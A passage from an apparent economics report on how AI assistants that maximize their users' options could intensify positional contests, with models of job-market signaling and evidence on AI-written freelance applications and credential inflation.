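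When interference is weaker, the result depends on how weak it is. Leshem and Zehavi describe a game in which two users can each keep to one band or spread power over two. When interference is slight, both do better by spreading out. At intermediate levels they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from dividing the bands but each has a reason to spread out anyway. When interference is stronger, a user does better by keeping to one band if the other spreads out. The outcome can also depend on where users start. According to *Competitive Spectrum Management with Incomplete Information* (2010), it is an equilibrium for users to spread over the full band and interfere with each other, but under some conditions there is also a point very close to equilibrium where they divide the band and each gets a higher data rate.

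Something like this may explain why Shah and colleagues' flock of 125 agents split into two streams. Those agents barely affected one another unless they were close together, whereas the two pendulums were joined by a tendon, so neither agent could move away. With very little strength, neither pendulum could swing upright. But when one agent maximized the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could get upright with much less strength, which is early evidence that changing the objective might help.

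The empowerment figures in both simulations allow for interference, but as an important simplification, each agent chose its next move as if all the others would do nothing. The agents therefore acted on something close to individually measured options, and the flock still organized itself fairly well. How destructive such an objective is seems to depend heavily on whether the agents can move elsewhere.

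People can need others around them to have any influence. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed varying numbers of agents on a grid, where each agent could sense only how crowded its surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at a middle density, because an agent on an otherwise empty grid could not detect any effect of its moves, and an agent on a packed grid could hardly move. When 1,000 agents each moved toward more empowering positions, they formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them. Average empowerment sometimes rose suddenly as a structure formed, but the structures eventually dissolved.

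In their later work on two agents in a shared environment, Capdepuy and colleagues found that a common signal could let the agents take turns, each using its full influence while the other stayed out of the way. They expected agents that maximize empowerment to coordinate spontaneously or to move apart where they could. People choosing careers or towns could plausibly do either, but neither would help ten people who want the same job unless they can take turns holding it.

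The economist Vlad Tarko, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, argues that markets tend to break up the worst status competitions into rival hierarchies. This could reduce total spending. Under the Tullock formula, ten people competing for one prize of 100,000 at *r* = 1 spend 90,000 in total. If they split into five pairs, each competing for a prize of 20,000, they spend 50,000. But some prizes are hard to split. For example, five jobs running small departments may be worth less in total than one job running a large one.

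According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Tullock dealt with the most wasteful contests by restricting entry or favoring somebody in advance. Favoritism saves effort, though few applicants would welcome it. When two people compete for 100,000 and equal effort gives them equal chances, they spend 25,000 each. In Corchón's model of a biased contest, if equal effort gives one of them a 90% chance, they spend only 9,000 each.

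### Aren't lost time and money also lost options?

A defender of empowerment could reply that the objective doesn't need a separate penalty for spending money or time. Money and time spent on a degree can't go toward something else, such as starting a business. An assistant that looks far enough ahead would see that this leaves fewer futures open to its user, and would hold back.

An extension of Ana and Ben's example shows that this is partly right. Suppose each has 30 units of effort and can put any of them into something the other person doesn't affect, such as learning to repair a house. Putting x units into this adds ½ log₂(1 + x) bits to those from the competition. Without the alternative, each assistant would put all 30 units into competing. With it, each assistant puts 10 units into competing and 20 into the alternative, which gives its user a total of 2.66 bits.

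But they would both do better if they put only 3 units each into the competition, which would give them 2.81 bits each. They can't stay there without an agreement, because if Ben puts in 3, Ana's assistant can raise her total to 3.13 bits by putting in 13.5. So even an assistant that counts every lost option would put more than three times as much effort into competing as would be best for both users.

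Money gives a similar result. Suppose the number of futures open to a person is proportional to their wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds one bit, and each assistant maximizes its user's expected bits after the contest. Ten people again compete for 100,000 at *r* = 1. If each has savings of a million, they spend about 8,700 each, close to the usual 9,000. With savings of 100,000 they spend about 6,500 each, and with 20,000 about 3,200. Counting in bits therefore reduces spending when the stakes are large compared with what people own. Spending does not fall to zero, because if nobody else spent anything, a tiny amount would be enough to win.

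In a contest model by the economist Alex Dickson and co-authors, people also spend proportionally less on a large prize if each further gain matters less than the one before. For small prizes the effect reverses, and competitors can spend more than the prize is worth. An objective measured in bits has such diminishing returns, so an assistant might compete quite hard for a minor opening on behalf of someone with few options.

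Better alternatives also draw people out of the competition, but the waste falls slowly as those alternatives improve. Corchón considers people who can either enter a contest or do productive work for a fixed return. At *r* = 1, the number who enter is the square root of the ratio of the prize to that return. If productive work pays 1,000, ten people compete for the prize of 100,000 and spend a total of 90,000. If it pays 4,000, five compete and spend 80,000. The return has to reach 25,000 before only two people compete, and they still spend 50,000.

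All of this assumes that the assistant plans far enough ahead to account for the losses. In the published simulations, agents looked ahead one step in Capdepuy and colleagues' work and 1.3 seconds in the pendulum experiment. An assistant that planned one year ahead would count a promotion this year but might leave out the savings its user will need at seventy.

The reply also fails for tedium and any other burden that doesn't reduce the user's future options. Here the assistant is in the same position as when Ana and Ben had no other use for their effort, so even a very small advantage over other people justifies a whole evening of dull work.

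## What happens to a signal of ability when everyone's assistant makes it cheaper?

In a Tullock contest, effort only changes who is likely to win. In a real competition for jobs, employers can also learn something from an applicant's effort. A carefully tailored application shows that the applicant understood the job and thought it worth an evening's work. Economists call this signaling, which means showing a hidden quality by doing something that is easier for those who have it. An assistant that writes the application in seconds saves the applicant that time, but the employer may learn less from the result.

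### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how schooling could raise people's wages even if it taught them nothing. The lecture slides *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* present a version in which less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Employers can't tell them apart, but they can see each person's level of schooling, y. Schooling costs a less able person y and an able person y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level y*, and 1 to everyone else.

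1. A less able person who reaches y* gains 1 in pay at a cost of y*. This isn't worth doing if y* is above 1.
2. An able person gains the same 1 at a cost of y*/2, which is worth doing if y* is below 2.
3. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. Employers find that people with the schooling do produce 2, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

Suppose half the workers are able and the required level of schooling is 1.1. The able workers spend 0.55 on schooling and keep 1.45, while the rest earn 1. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average output, 1.5, and both groups would be better off. But an able worker who was the only one to skip school would earn only 1, so all the able workers keep going.

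Able workers gain from the signal when they are rare. If one worker in five is able, employers would pay everyone 1.2 without a signal. The signal raises an able worker's net pay by 0.25 and lowers everyone else's by 0.2.

Schooling is pure waste in this example because each worker produces the same amount whether or not employers know who is able. In lecture notes on Spence's paper, the economist David Autor generalizes that people can profit from revealing information even when its value to society is less than the cost of revealing it.

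Information about ability benefits society when employers can use it to put people in the right jobs. As this report's own extension of the example, suppose that in some jobs an able worker produces an extra *m*, but a less able worker does so much damage that employers hire only people they know to be able. The able now earn 2 + *m*, so the signal has to deter less able people from seeking a raise of 1 + *m*. If employers require 10% more of the signal than the minimum needed to deter them, each able person spends 0.55 × (1 + *m*) on it, which is less than the extra output only if *m* is above about 1.22. The threshold is this high because a larger *m* also makes the raise more attractive to the less able, so the able have to spend more on the signal.

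### What do assistants change?

Suppose each unit of the signal costs a less able person L and an able person H, and the raise is still 1. Less able people won't acquire the signal if the required level is above 1/L, and able people will if it is below 1/H. At the lowest level that deters less able people, able people spend H/L. This amount depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it stays the same if assistants reduce both costs by the same proportion.

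The table applies this to assistants that lower the costs in different ways. Half the workers are able, and the required level is always 10% above the minimum.

| Effect of assistants | L | H | Levels that separate | Required level | The able spend | The able net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Halve both costs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 4 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
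| Help the less able more | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 to 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Make the costs equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | none | none | 0 | 1.5 |
| Help the able more | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 to 5 | 1.375 | 0.275 | 1.725 |

If assistants halve the cost of schooling for both groups, employers end up requiring twice as much of it. The old requirement of 1.1 would cost less able people only 0.55 and earn them a raise of 1, so they would all meet it. Employers would notice that people with 1.1 produce only 1.5 on average, and would raise the requirement. Once it reaches 2.2, the groups separate again and the able spend exactly what they spent before. The cost of effort cancels out, as it did in the Tullock contest.

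If assistants help the less able more, the able have to spend more of their raise to stand out. As the signal's cost to the less able approaches its cost to the able, the able end up with barely more than if they hadn't signaled. When the costs are equal, no level of the signal separates the two groups, so employers stop paying for it. In this example everyone gains from that change, because all workers now earn 1.5. If only one worker in five were able, everyone would earn 1.2, and the able would lose if they had been keeping more than that after the cost of signaling.

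An assistant that helps the able more has the opposite effect. The able can then stand out at half the original cost and net more than the 1.5 they would earn with no signal.

These results assume that people weigh the raise against the effort, and an assistant that maximizes empowerment might not. Suppose each person can put in up to 5 units of effort without closing off any other futures. A less able person's assistant would then help them reach any level up to 5 if this made a better job available, so only levels above 5 would separate the groups. At 5.5, the able would put in 2.75 units of effort to earn 1 more. That is five times their effort in Spence's example, where a lower level is enough because the less able decide it isn't worth reaching. Halving the effort each level takes for both groups would not help, because the less able could then reach 10.

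### Did written applications signal ability?

The best evidence on how AI affects a signal comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications they received. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website added its own tool that writes a proposal in one click.

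They measured effort as the time between an applicant's first click on the job post and submitting the application. To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade each proposal against the job post on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a total from 0 to 18. Five questions concerned the specific job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. These counted double, and scored zero if the proposal was nearly a copy of another by the same person. The other four covered skills, experience, grammar and tone. On a small sample, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

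Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. When the same person spent longer on an application, the proposal was usually more tailored. Workers who had spent longer also more often finished the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see how long a worker had spent, but they could see the tailoring and were willing to pay more for it. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149.

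Galdin and Silbert observed the following changes:

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application, in minutes | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Price cut equal to one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer seriously considered | about 12 | about 17 |

(The later figures for tailoring, time and price come from the last four months of the data, the others from the whole period after ChatGPT.)

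Proposal scores varied more than before, but tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's tool, which averaged 11.9 points, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted a five-star result, so careful workers still did better work, but employers could no longer recognize them by their proposals.

This looks more like a partial collapse of the signal than inflation. Employers gave the score less weight rather than simply asking for a higher one, although they still placed some value on a tailored proposal.

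### Did people save any effort?

After ChatGPT, each application took about a quarter less time, but each job attracted more than twice as many applications. Multiplying the averages gives about 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. Employers filled a slightly smaller share of jobs than before, so applicants as a group spent roughly 60% more time competing for the same amount of work. This estimate is rough because Galdin and Silbert had usable times for 60% of the earlier applications and 76% of the later ones.

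The extra applications are consistent with a positional arms race, but AI may not have caused them all. The number of people applying rose by 46%, and the average number of applications each sent rose by 23%. Easier proposal writing could well have drawn in newcomers, but so could a shortage of coding work elsewhere.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over a shorter period and found no large jump in applications when the site introduced its tool. They think this may be because Freelancer.com limits how many applications a worker can send each month. They also cite a *New York Times* report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45% in a year, which many people attribute to AI. That figure doesn't separate AI from other causes either, but it suggests that volume can rise a lot where applying is easy.

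In Spence's model, less able people stop signaling when it isn't worth it. When applying takes almost no effort, many more people may apply for jobs they have little chance of getting, and employers can't read every application. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications that employers seriously considered fell by about 14 percentage points, so some of the extra effort went into proposals that nobody read.

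### What did employers look at instead?

Cui and colleagues studied the website's writing tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with workers who couldn't. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job post.

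Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. People whose earlier letters had been generic gained the most. The gain from having access was 54% smaller for each standard deviation by which a worker's earlier letters had been more tailored than average. In the model's terms, L was falling faster than H if people who wrote generic letters were also less suited to the work.

The evidence that the tool helped its users get callbacks (private conversations with the employer) is weaker. Access raised the chance of a callback by about 5%, but this result didn't hold when Cui and colleagues relaxed their assumptions.

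The change across the whole market was clearer. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the decline may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Employers who had hired on the website before reacted more strongly than newcomers, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

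Employers also discounted letters that workers had written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with it. People who kept writing careful letters themselves therefore lost part of the benefit of that care because others used assistants. An assistant that measured only its own user's options would not account for this loss to other people.

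Meanwhile, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. The score summarizes past jobs and reviews on the website, so an assistant can't produce it in one click. Employers seem to have used it mainly to decide whom to talk to, since its link with final offers hardly changed.

In the five months after the tool's release, Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed, or what workers earned. Employers may have partly replaced letters with reputation when judging workers. The findings are somewhat reassuring about the harm from losing a signal, but they come from a market where nearly every experienced worker has public reviews. Relying on reviews also favors established workers over newcomers, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

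Workers submitted over three quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of creating them, but extra effort was still associated with winning jobs. The average chance of winning was 0.44%, and it was 0.29 percentage points higher when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft. People may take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the increase. Even so, an assistant would have reason to suggest three more minutes of work on every application. If everyone followed that advice, employers would presumably start discounting the edits too.

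### How costly would it be to lose the signal completely?

Neither study had data from a market without written signals, so Galdin and Silbert simulated one. They used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability, the lowest price each would accept for a job, and how much employers valued ability. They then recalculated who would get each job if proposals took no effort to write and gave employers no information. Simulated employers could see only the price and a few facts about the worker, such as reputation and country.

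Compared with the simulated market that still had signals:

- Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often.
- They hired workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.
- Average wages fell by 5%.
- Workers' total gains fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time writing.
- Employers' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for worse hires.
- Total gains to workers and employers fell by 1%.

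Without useful proposals, workers compete mainly on price. More able workers on the website tended to need somewhat higher pay, so they lost work to people who would accept less. Employers could hardly identify them by other means, because reputation and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals had signaled.

The 1% loss already accounts for the time people saved on writing. The benefit of proposals therefore slightly exceeded the value of the time spent writing them, unlike schooling in Spence's example. That is plausible for a signal that took a minute and a half to produce, but the result could easily differ for one that took years.

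The simulation shows an extreme case. In the real market, tailoring kept some of its value, and Cui and colleagues saw no fall in wages. But their data cover only a few months, and they measured wages against each job's minimum budget instead of estimating workers' ability, so they could easily have missed a gradual shift toward less able workers. The two results are compatible if employers lost only part of the information and recovered some of that from other sources.

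### Can AI make a signal sharper?

The last row of the table, where assistants help the able more, has some support. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, modeled an applicant whose pitch is the sum of four things:

pitch quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

An employer sees only a total that includes both expertise and effort, and has to work out the expertise. In this model every applicant puts in the same effort and employers allow for it, so effort doesn't help anyone stand out. But an applicant who put in less would look less expert than they were. This creates a small arms race in which everyone works to avoid falling behind.

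AI adds a second unknown, because some people get a bigger boost than others. Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 2, the values Cowgill and colleagues use for illustration. An employer who learned nothing from the pitch would have an average squared error of 1. A pitch written without AI cuts this to 0.5. If everyone has AI and the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.75. With these variances, AI that helps experts only slightly more than others still makes the employer less accurate, because accuracy improves only if the correlation between expertise and boost is above about 0.44.

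In the model, applicants' effort is proportional to how much employers rely on the pitch. When the boost is unrelated to expertise, employers rely on the pitch half as much, so applicants put in half the effort. If employers didn't trust the pitch at all, applicants would have no reason to compete on it. This is the main reason to doubt that making a signal easier to produce always increases effort, although applicants could put their effort into another signal that employers still trust.

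Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. Each writer pitched for a job or business idea in a field where they had experience and in one where they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The judges knew whether ChatGPT had been available and estimated how likely the writer was to have real experience.

When pitches were written with ChatGPT, the judges' errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The judges also became 6% to 9% more interested in paying for further checks, such as a background investigation. Cowgill explained to Benzell and Fradkin in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)* that weak pitches improved a lot and strong ones only a little, so they became more similar in quality.

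For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the judges became more accurate. One explanation in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* is that these experts knew their field's technical vocabulary in English, so they could direct ChatGPT better. Help with language can reveal ability that a language barrier hides. This fits an earlier experiment that Cui and colleagues cite, in which writing help that mainly corrected spelling and grammar got more people hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them.

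Fradkin objected that the participants were hardly experts, since they came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and earned about $12 an hour. He regarded the study as a proof of concept whose exact numbers mean little for real hiring. Cowgill replied that the model assumes only that some people know more than others. That is fair, but it doesn't make the 4% to 9% more applicable to real employers.

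The pitches were also poor signals of experience. Half the writers were experienced, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Across all conditions, judges were right 54% of the time when they were most confident that a writer was experienced. An additional 4% to 9% error is a small loss, mainly because judges could learn so little from the pitches.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments from Tilburg University in which language models also improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most. But the applicants didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters care less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly. That gives applicants a reason to write their own letters again, if recruiters can tell the difference.

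Cowgill suggested that AI's effect on the signal also depends on the design of the test. There is a limit to how good a cover letter can be, and AI brings weak writers closer to that limit, which strong writers have nearly reached. On a task with no such limit, such as an open-ended data analysis, AI might widen experts' lead. Employers could then make the signal more informative by setting harder tasks, but applicants would have to spend more time on them.

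### Does competition move to signals that are harder to fake?

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories, and the judges in the pitch experiments wanted background checks. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin expects employers to use more live interviews and tests, at least for valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest.

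These replacements differ in how much they waste. If an employer hires one person for the first tenth of a job and keeps them, no work is wasted. If five people each do the same first tenth in the hope of being chosen, half a job's worth of labor goes into picking one worker. A work history takes months to build, but the work is useful to the people who paid for it. An assistant might reasonably advise a newcomer to take a few badly paid jobs for the reviews. When all newcomers do this, the pay for those first jobs falls further and the reviews distinguish them less.

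Harder-to-fake signals also appear to be losing value. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, another freelance website, from 2021 to early 2026. They estimated how much workers' self-descriptions, their education and past employment, and their reputation on the website helped predict who got work. After ChatGPT's release, the combined importance of these three kinds of information fell by 7.8% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation, compared with occupations that were not exposed. The importance of price rose by 1.1%. In the final year of the data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

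Part of this follows from the method, since the measured importance of all the information has to fall when demand falls, and demand for these workers fell by about 7%. But price still became more important. Siddiq and Zhang explain this by arguing that AI makes the work more alike, so employers have less reason to care who does it. A degree can lose value without anyone faking one if employers no longer expect it to improve the translation.

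This doesn't necessarily contradict what Cui and colleagues found. Employers could have relied more on reputation than on letters in 2023 and later come to rely less on both, relative to price, as AI does more of the work. The profiles in the Upwork study date from March 2026, so they only approximate what employers saw in earlier years.

When workers compete by cutting their prices, employers gain what the workers lose, but when they all spend an evening on applications to signal their ability, that time is lost. A shift from signaling to price competition could therefore reduce wasted effort while making workers poorer, much as the simulated market left workers worse off and employers about as well off as before.

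The evidence on written applications and pitches comes from fairly simple writing tools, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Cui and colleagues expect better tools to erode other signals over time. They also note that first-time job seekers and college applicants have no reviews. Their remaining signals are harder to replace, and school records are among the few that take years to earn.

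## Have degrees lost value as more people earned them?

An assistant can't produce a degree overnight, but a degree can also lose value because more people have one. Sociologists and economists call this credential inflation. Fred Hirsch compared it to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which helps one person see better but helps no one if everybody does it.

Hirsch blamed the scarcity of good jobs, but the sociologist Randall Collins put more weight on who sets the requirements. In *The Credential Society* (1979), he argued that people learn most of their job skills at work, and that groups competing for the best positions use educational requirements to keep others out. He treated credentials as a kind of currency that loses value as schools issue more of it.

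People who say that degrees have lost value may mean any of three things:

- Employers ask for higher qualifications for the same work.
- A degree pays partly because it ranks its holder above other people.
- Society gains less from a year of schooling than the student does.

The claim that employers ask for degrees more often needs separate evidence from the claim that degrees raise pay by ranking people. Employers could start asking for degrees because graduates have become plentiful, even if college taught all of them something useful. In a country where requirements haven't changed for decades, degrees could still raise pay entirely by ranking people.

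### Do employers ask for more than the job needs?

In *Dismissed by Degrees*, Fuller and Raman (2017) analyzed 26 million American job ads from 2015. For occupations in which only some employers asked for a bachelor's degree, they compared the share of ads asking for one with the share of workers who had one. A degree was required in 67% of ads for supervisors of production workers, but only 16% of people already in the job had one. They estimate that, across all occupations with such a gap, 6.2 million workers might not qualify for their own job at another company.

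A gap like this doesn't prove that requirements have risen. Fuller and Raman follow only one occupation over several years, supervisors of office workers, and the share of ads that required a degree was 71% in 2010 and 70% in 2015.

Employers also may not insist on the degrees they ask for. The share of office supervisors with a degree rose only from 31% to 34% over those five years. In 2015, employers posted 171,000 ads for this job, enough to replace about one in eight of the 1.4 million people who held it. If they had filled that many jobs every year, and 70% of the hires had been graduates, about half of all supervisors would have had degrees by 2015. Graduates tend to quit these jobs sooner, which could explain part of the difference, but employers probably also hired many people without the degree they had asked for.

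The recession that began in 2007 provides better evidence of rising requirements. Fuller and Raman cite an analysis of 68 million online job ads in which the share asking for a bachelor's degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, when many graduates were out of work. The share fell again once workers became harder to find. The mix of jobs on offer may have changed too, but the work probably didn't become harder and then easier within a few years. This episode suggests that credential inflation can sometimes be reversed, although some researchers describe it as irreversible.

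Over longer periods, many jobs have become harder. According to the Cooper Center, American employment grew by 50% between 1980 and 2015, while employment grew by 83% in occupations that need more sophisticated social skills and by 77% in those that need analytical skills. Fuller and Raman surveyed 600 business and personnel managers and concluded that employers ask for degrees mainly because work is changing fast and because they misjudge the costs and benefits of hiring graduates.

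Their evidence for misjudgment is suggestive. Ads for office supervisors listed nearly the same skills whether or not they asked for a degree, with nine of the top ten in common. But employers who wanted a graduate offered an average of $65,200, against $51,100 from those who did not insist on one. Either these employers were paying 28% more for much the same work, or the jobs differed in ways that a list of skills doesn't capture. "Budgeting" can mean very different things in a small office and a large one. In the survey, many employers reported that experienced non-graduates performed about as well as graduates, which favors the first explanation. (One of the project's partners promotes the hiring of young people who are out of school and work, so it had some interest in this result.)

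Many employers have since promised to stop requiring degrees, but hiring has been slow to change. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin call this the "long road from pronouncements to practice" in the subtitle of *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024). Removing the degree requirement from a job ad changes little if the recruiter still prefers graduates or the company was already hiring people without degrees.

### Does other people's schooling change what yours is worth?

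Suppose a state raises the age at which children may leave school from 15 to 16. Under human capital theory, which holds that schooling pays only because it teaches useful skills, the law should affect only the children who would have left at 15. In a signaling model like Spence's, it also affects those who would have left at 16 anyway, because employers can no longer tell the two groups apart. Some will therefore stay until 17 to stand out, which gives those who had planned to leave at 17 a reason to stay longer.

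Lang and Kropp (1986), in *Human Capital Versus Sorting*, tested this prediction with American school attendance laws. They found that the laws raised enrollment even in age groups that were free to leave school. However, states may pass such laws when families already want more schooling for their children, which could also explain the increase.

More recent laws had smaller effects. According to *Would More Compulsory Schooling Help Disadvantaged Youth?*, raising the leaving age above 16 slightly increased the share of students who finished high school and the share who went to college. The increase in college attendance could be a ripple of the kind Lang and Kropp describe, or it could simply be that students who finish high school because of the law can then apply to college.

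A new university can lead some people who don't attend it to get less schooling. *Human Capital Versus Signaling Models* (Bedard, 1998) compared local labor markets with and without universities, using data on young Americans from the late 1960s and early 1970s, and found higher high school dropout rates in those with a university. If school only teaches skills, a nearby university should raise college enrollment without changing the dropout rate.

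Signaling could lead more students to drop out of high school when a university opens. In an invented town, workers fall into three equally large groups, producing 3, 2 and 1 per person. Without a university, the two more productive groups both stop at a high school diploma, so employers pay diploma holders their average output of 2.5 and dropouts 1. When a university opens, the most productive group goes there, and employers pay workers with only a diploma 2. The gain from finishing high school falls from 1.5 to 1. A student who needs a gain of at least 1.2 to finish would have stayed before but now drops out, even though the high school's teaching hasn't changed.

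Towns with universities may also differ in other ways, such as how many jobs they offer teenagers. Still, Lang and Kropp studied a different policy and a different group of students than Bedard did, and both studies found changes among people who, according to human capital theory, should not have reacted. Both results would be hard to explain if schooling had no ranking value at all.

Neither study measures how large that value is. A slight loss in a diploma's value could change the plans of students who were nearly indifferent about staying in school.

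### What is the piece of paper worth?

Pay often rises more when somebody completes a degree than it does for each year of study along the way. Economists call this the sheepskin effect. Bryan Caplan writes in his blog post *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"* that most researchers take it as evidence of signaling. It could also reflect skill, if three years of a four-year program are of little use without the fourth.

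One way to isolate the signal is to compare people with the same skills, only some of whom have the certificate. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, did this with the GED, a set of five tests that Americans who left high school early can pass to earn an equivalent credential. States set different pass marks, so the same scores could earn a certificate in one state and not in another. After allowing for differences between the states' labor markets, Tyler and colleagues found that the GED raised the annual earnings of young white dropouts by 10% to 19%. They found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts, which they called a puzzle.

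Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, found a very different result for the regular diploma. They compared students who barely passed the exams required for graduation with students who barely failed them. Their earlier estimates, from 2010, used students in Florida and Texas who took the exam at the end of twelfth grade after failing at least once. Students on either side of the pass mark should be about equally able, but passing raised the chance of getting a diploma by about half. The estimated effect of the diploma on earnings was within 1% of zero, and they could rule out an effect above about 7%.

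Most of the other evidence agrees with them. In *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, Lofstrom and Tyler (2008) compared people with equal scores before and after Texas raised its pass mark in 1997, and found no sign that the certificate itself raised earnings. They suspected this might be because the Texas pass mark had long been low, which would have given employers little reason to be impressed. A review by Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), *The GED*, found that the certificate has minimal value in the labor market.

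Employers might ignore a high school diploma because they can interview applicants and watch new employees work, and because the diploma is hard to verify. An applicant's former school has no legal obligation to answer an employer's questions, so some applicants probably claim diplomas they don't have, and employers discount the claim.

These results put a fairly low upper limit on the value of a certificate to people who only just earn it. They are weaker evidence about university degrees, which are easier to check. They also don't measure the value of other signals, such as what employers infer from years in school, because students just above and just below the pass mark had spent about the same number of years there.

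### Does society gain as much as the student?

In *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022) estimated both gains from the same Norwegian reform, which lengthened compulsory schooling at different times in different municipalities. Their method depends on what employers know.

1. Suppose an employer knows that a law kept everybody from a certain town in school longer. The extra schooling then reveals nothing about a worker's ability, so the employer pays only for what it taught. The rise in pay measures the gain in output, which Aryal and colleagues call the social return.
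2. An employer who doesn't know about the law takes the extra schooling as a sign of ability as well, and pays more. The rise in pay is then the private return, which is what people gain if they decide by themselves to stay in school.

Aryal and colleagues treat the reform as visible to employers in Norway's central municipalities and hidden from employers elsewhere. They estimate that each year of schooling has a private return of 7.9% and a social return of 5.5%. The 2.4-percentage-point difference, about 30% of the private return, comes from looking more able than other people. This share ranges from 28% to 34% across versions of the analysis.

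The split depends heavily on the assumption about what employers knew. If some employers in the central municipalities didn't know about the reform, the 5.5% includes some signaling, and if some elsewhere did know, the 7.9% leaves some signaling out. Either error would make the true signaling share larger than 30%. But the social return here covers only a worker's own output, so society gains more than 5.5% if educated people also make their colleagues more productive or commit fewer crimes.

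The difference matters for deciding when another year of school is wasteful. Leaving tuition aside, a year in school costs about a year's pay, and over a long career it returns roughly 7.9% a year to the student and 5.5% to society. The extra year is worthwhile for both if other investments return 3%, but if they return 7%, the student still gains while society loses. An assistant that worked only for the student would consider only the 7.9% return.

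Other reforms have had widely varying results. *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?* estimates that compulsory schooling laws keep as many as a quarter of potential dropouts in American schools. Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Till von Wachter report that most studies of such laws find returns of 10% to 15%, but their own study found no effect on wages in Germany.

Attendance laws are public, so employers may well know that a worker stayed in school because of the law, not ability. If they do, returns of 10% to 15% mostly reflect skill, which is a problem for Collins's argument. By the same reasoning, the German result would mean that the extra schooling taught nothing employers would pay for. Pischke and von Wachter found no explanation in Germany's labor market institutions or apprenticeships. They suspect that German children had already learned the skills that matter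 most at work.

There is also direct evidence that schooling improves some abilities, and an employer who pays for those abilities is paying for more than a worker's educational rank. Aryal and colleagues report that an additional year of schooling raised IQ scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or nearly 4 IQ points.

### If degrees are inflated, why do they still pay?

In the United States, graduates' pay advantage over people who stopped at high school grew during much of the period from 1980 to the mid-2010s, even though the share of adults with a four-year degree doubled from about one in six to one in three. In 2016, according to *Dismissed by Degrees*, the median graduate earned $1,156 a week, compared with $756 for people who had attended college without getting any degree.

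The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe this as a race between education and technology, in which new technology has raised demand for educated workers faster than schools and colleges have supplied them. That explanation has a lot of support and fits the growth in jobs that need social and analytical skills. It implies that many of the additional graduates went into kinds of work that had been scarcer before. Freiman's argument that growth can create better jobs without changing anybody's rank depends on something like this explanation being true.

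But a stable college wage premium is weaker evidence against credential inflation than it looks. In a simple model, workers' output is spread evenly from 0 to 100, college teaches them nothing, the most productive attend, and employers pay graduates and non-graduates the average output of their group.

| Share with a degree | Graduates' pay | Everyone else's pay | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
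| One in six | 91.7 | 41.7 | 50 | 2.2 |
| One in three | 83.3 | 33.3 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Two in three | 66.7 | 16.7 | 50 | 4.0 |

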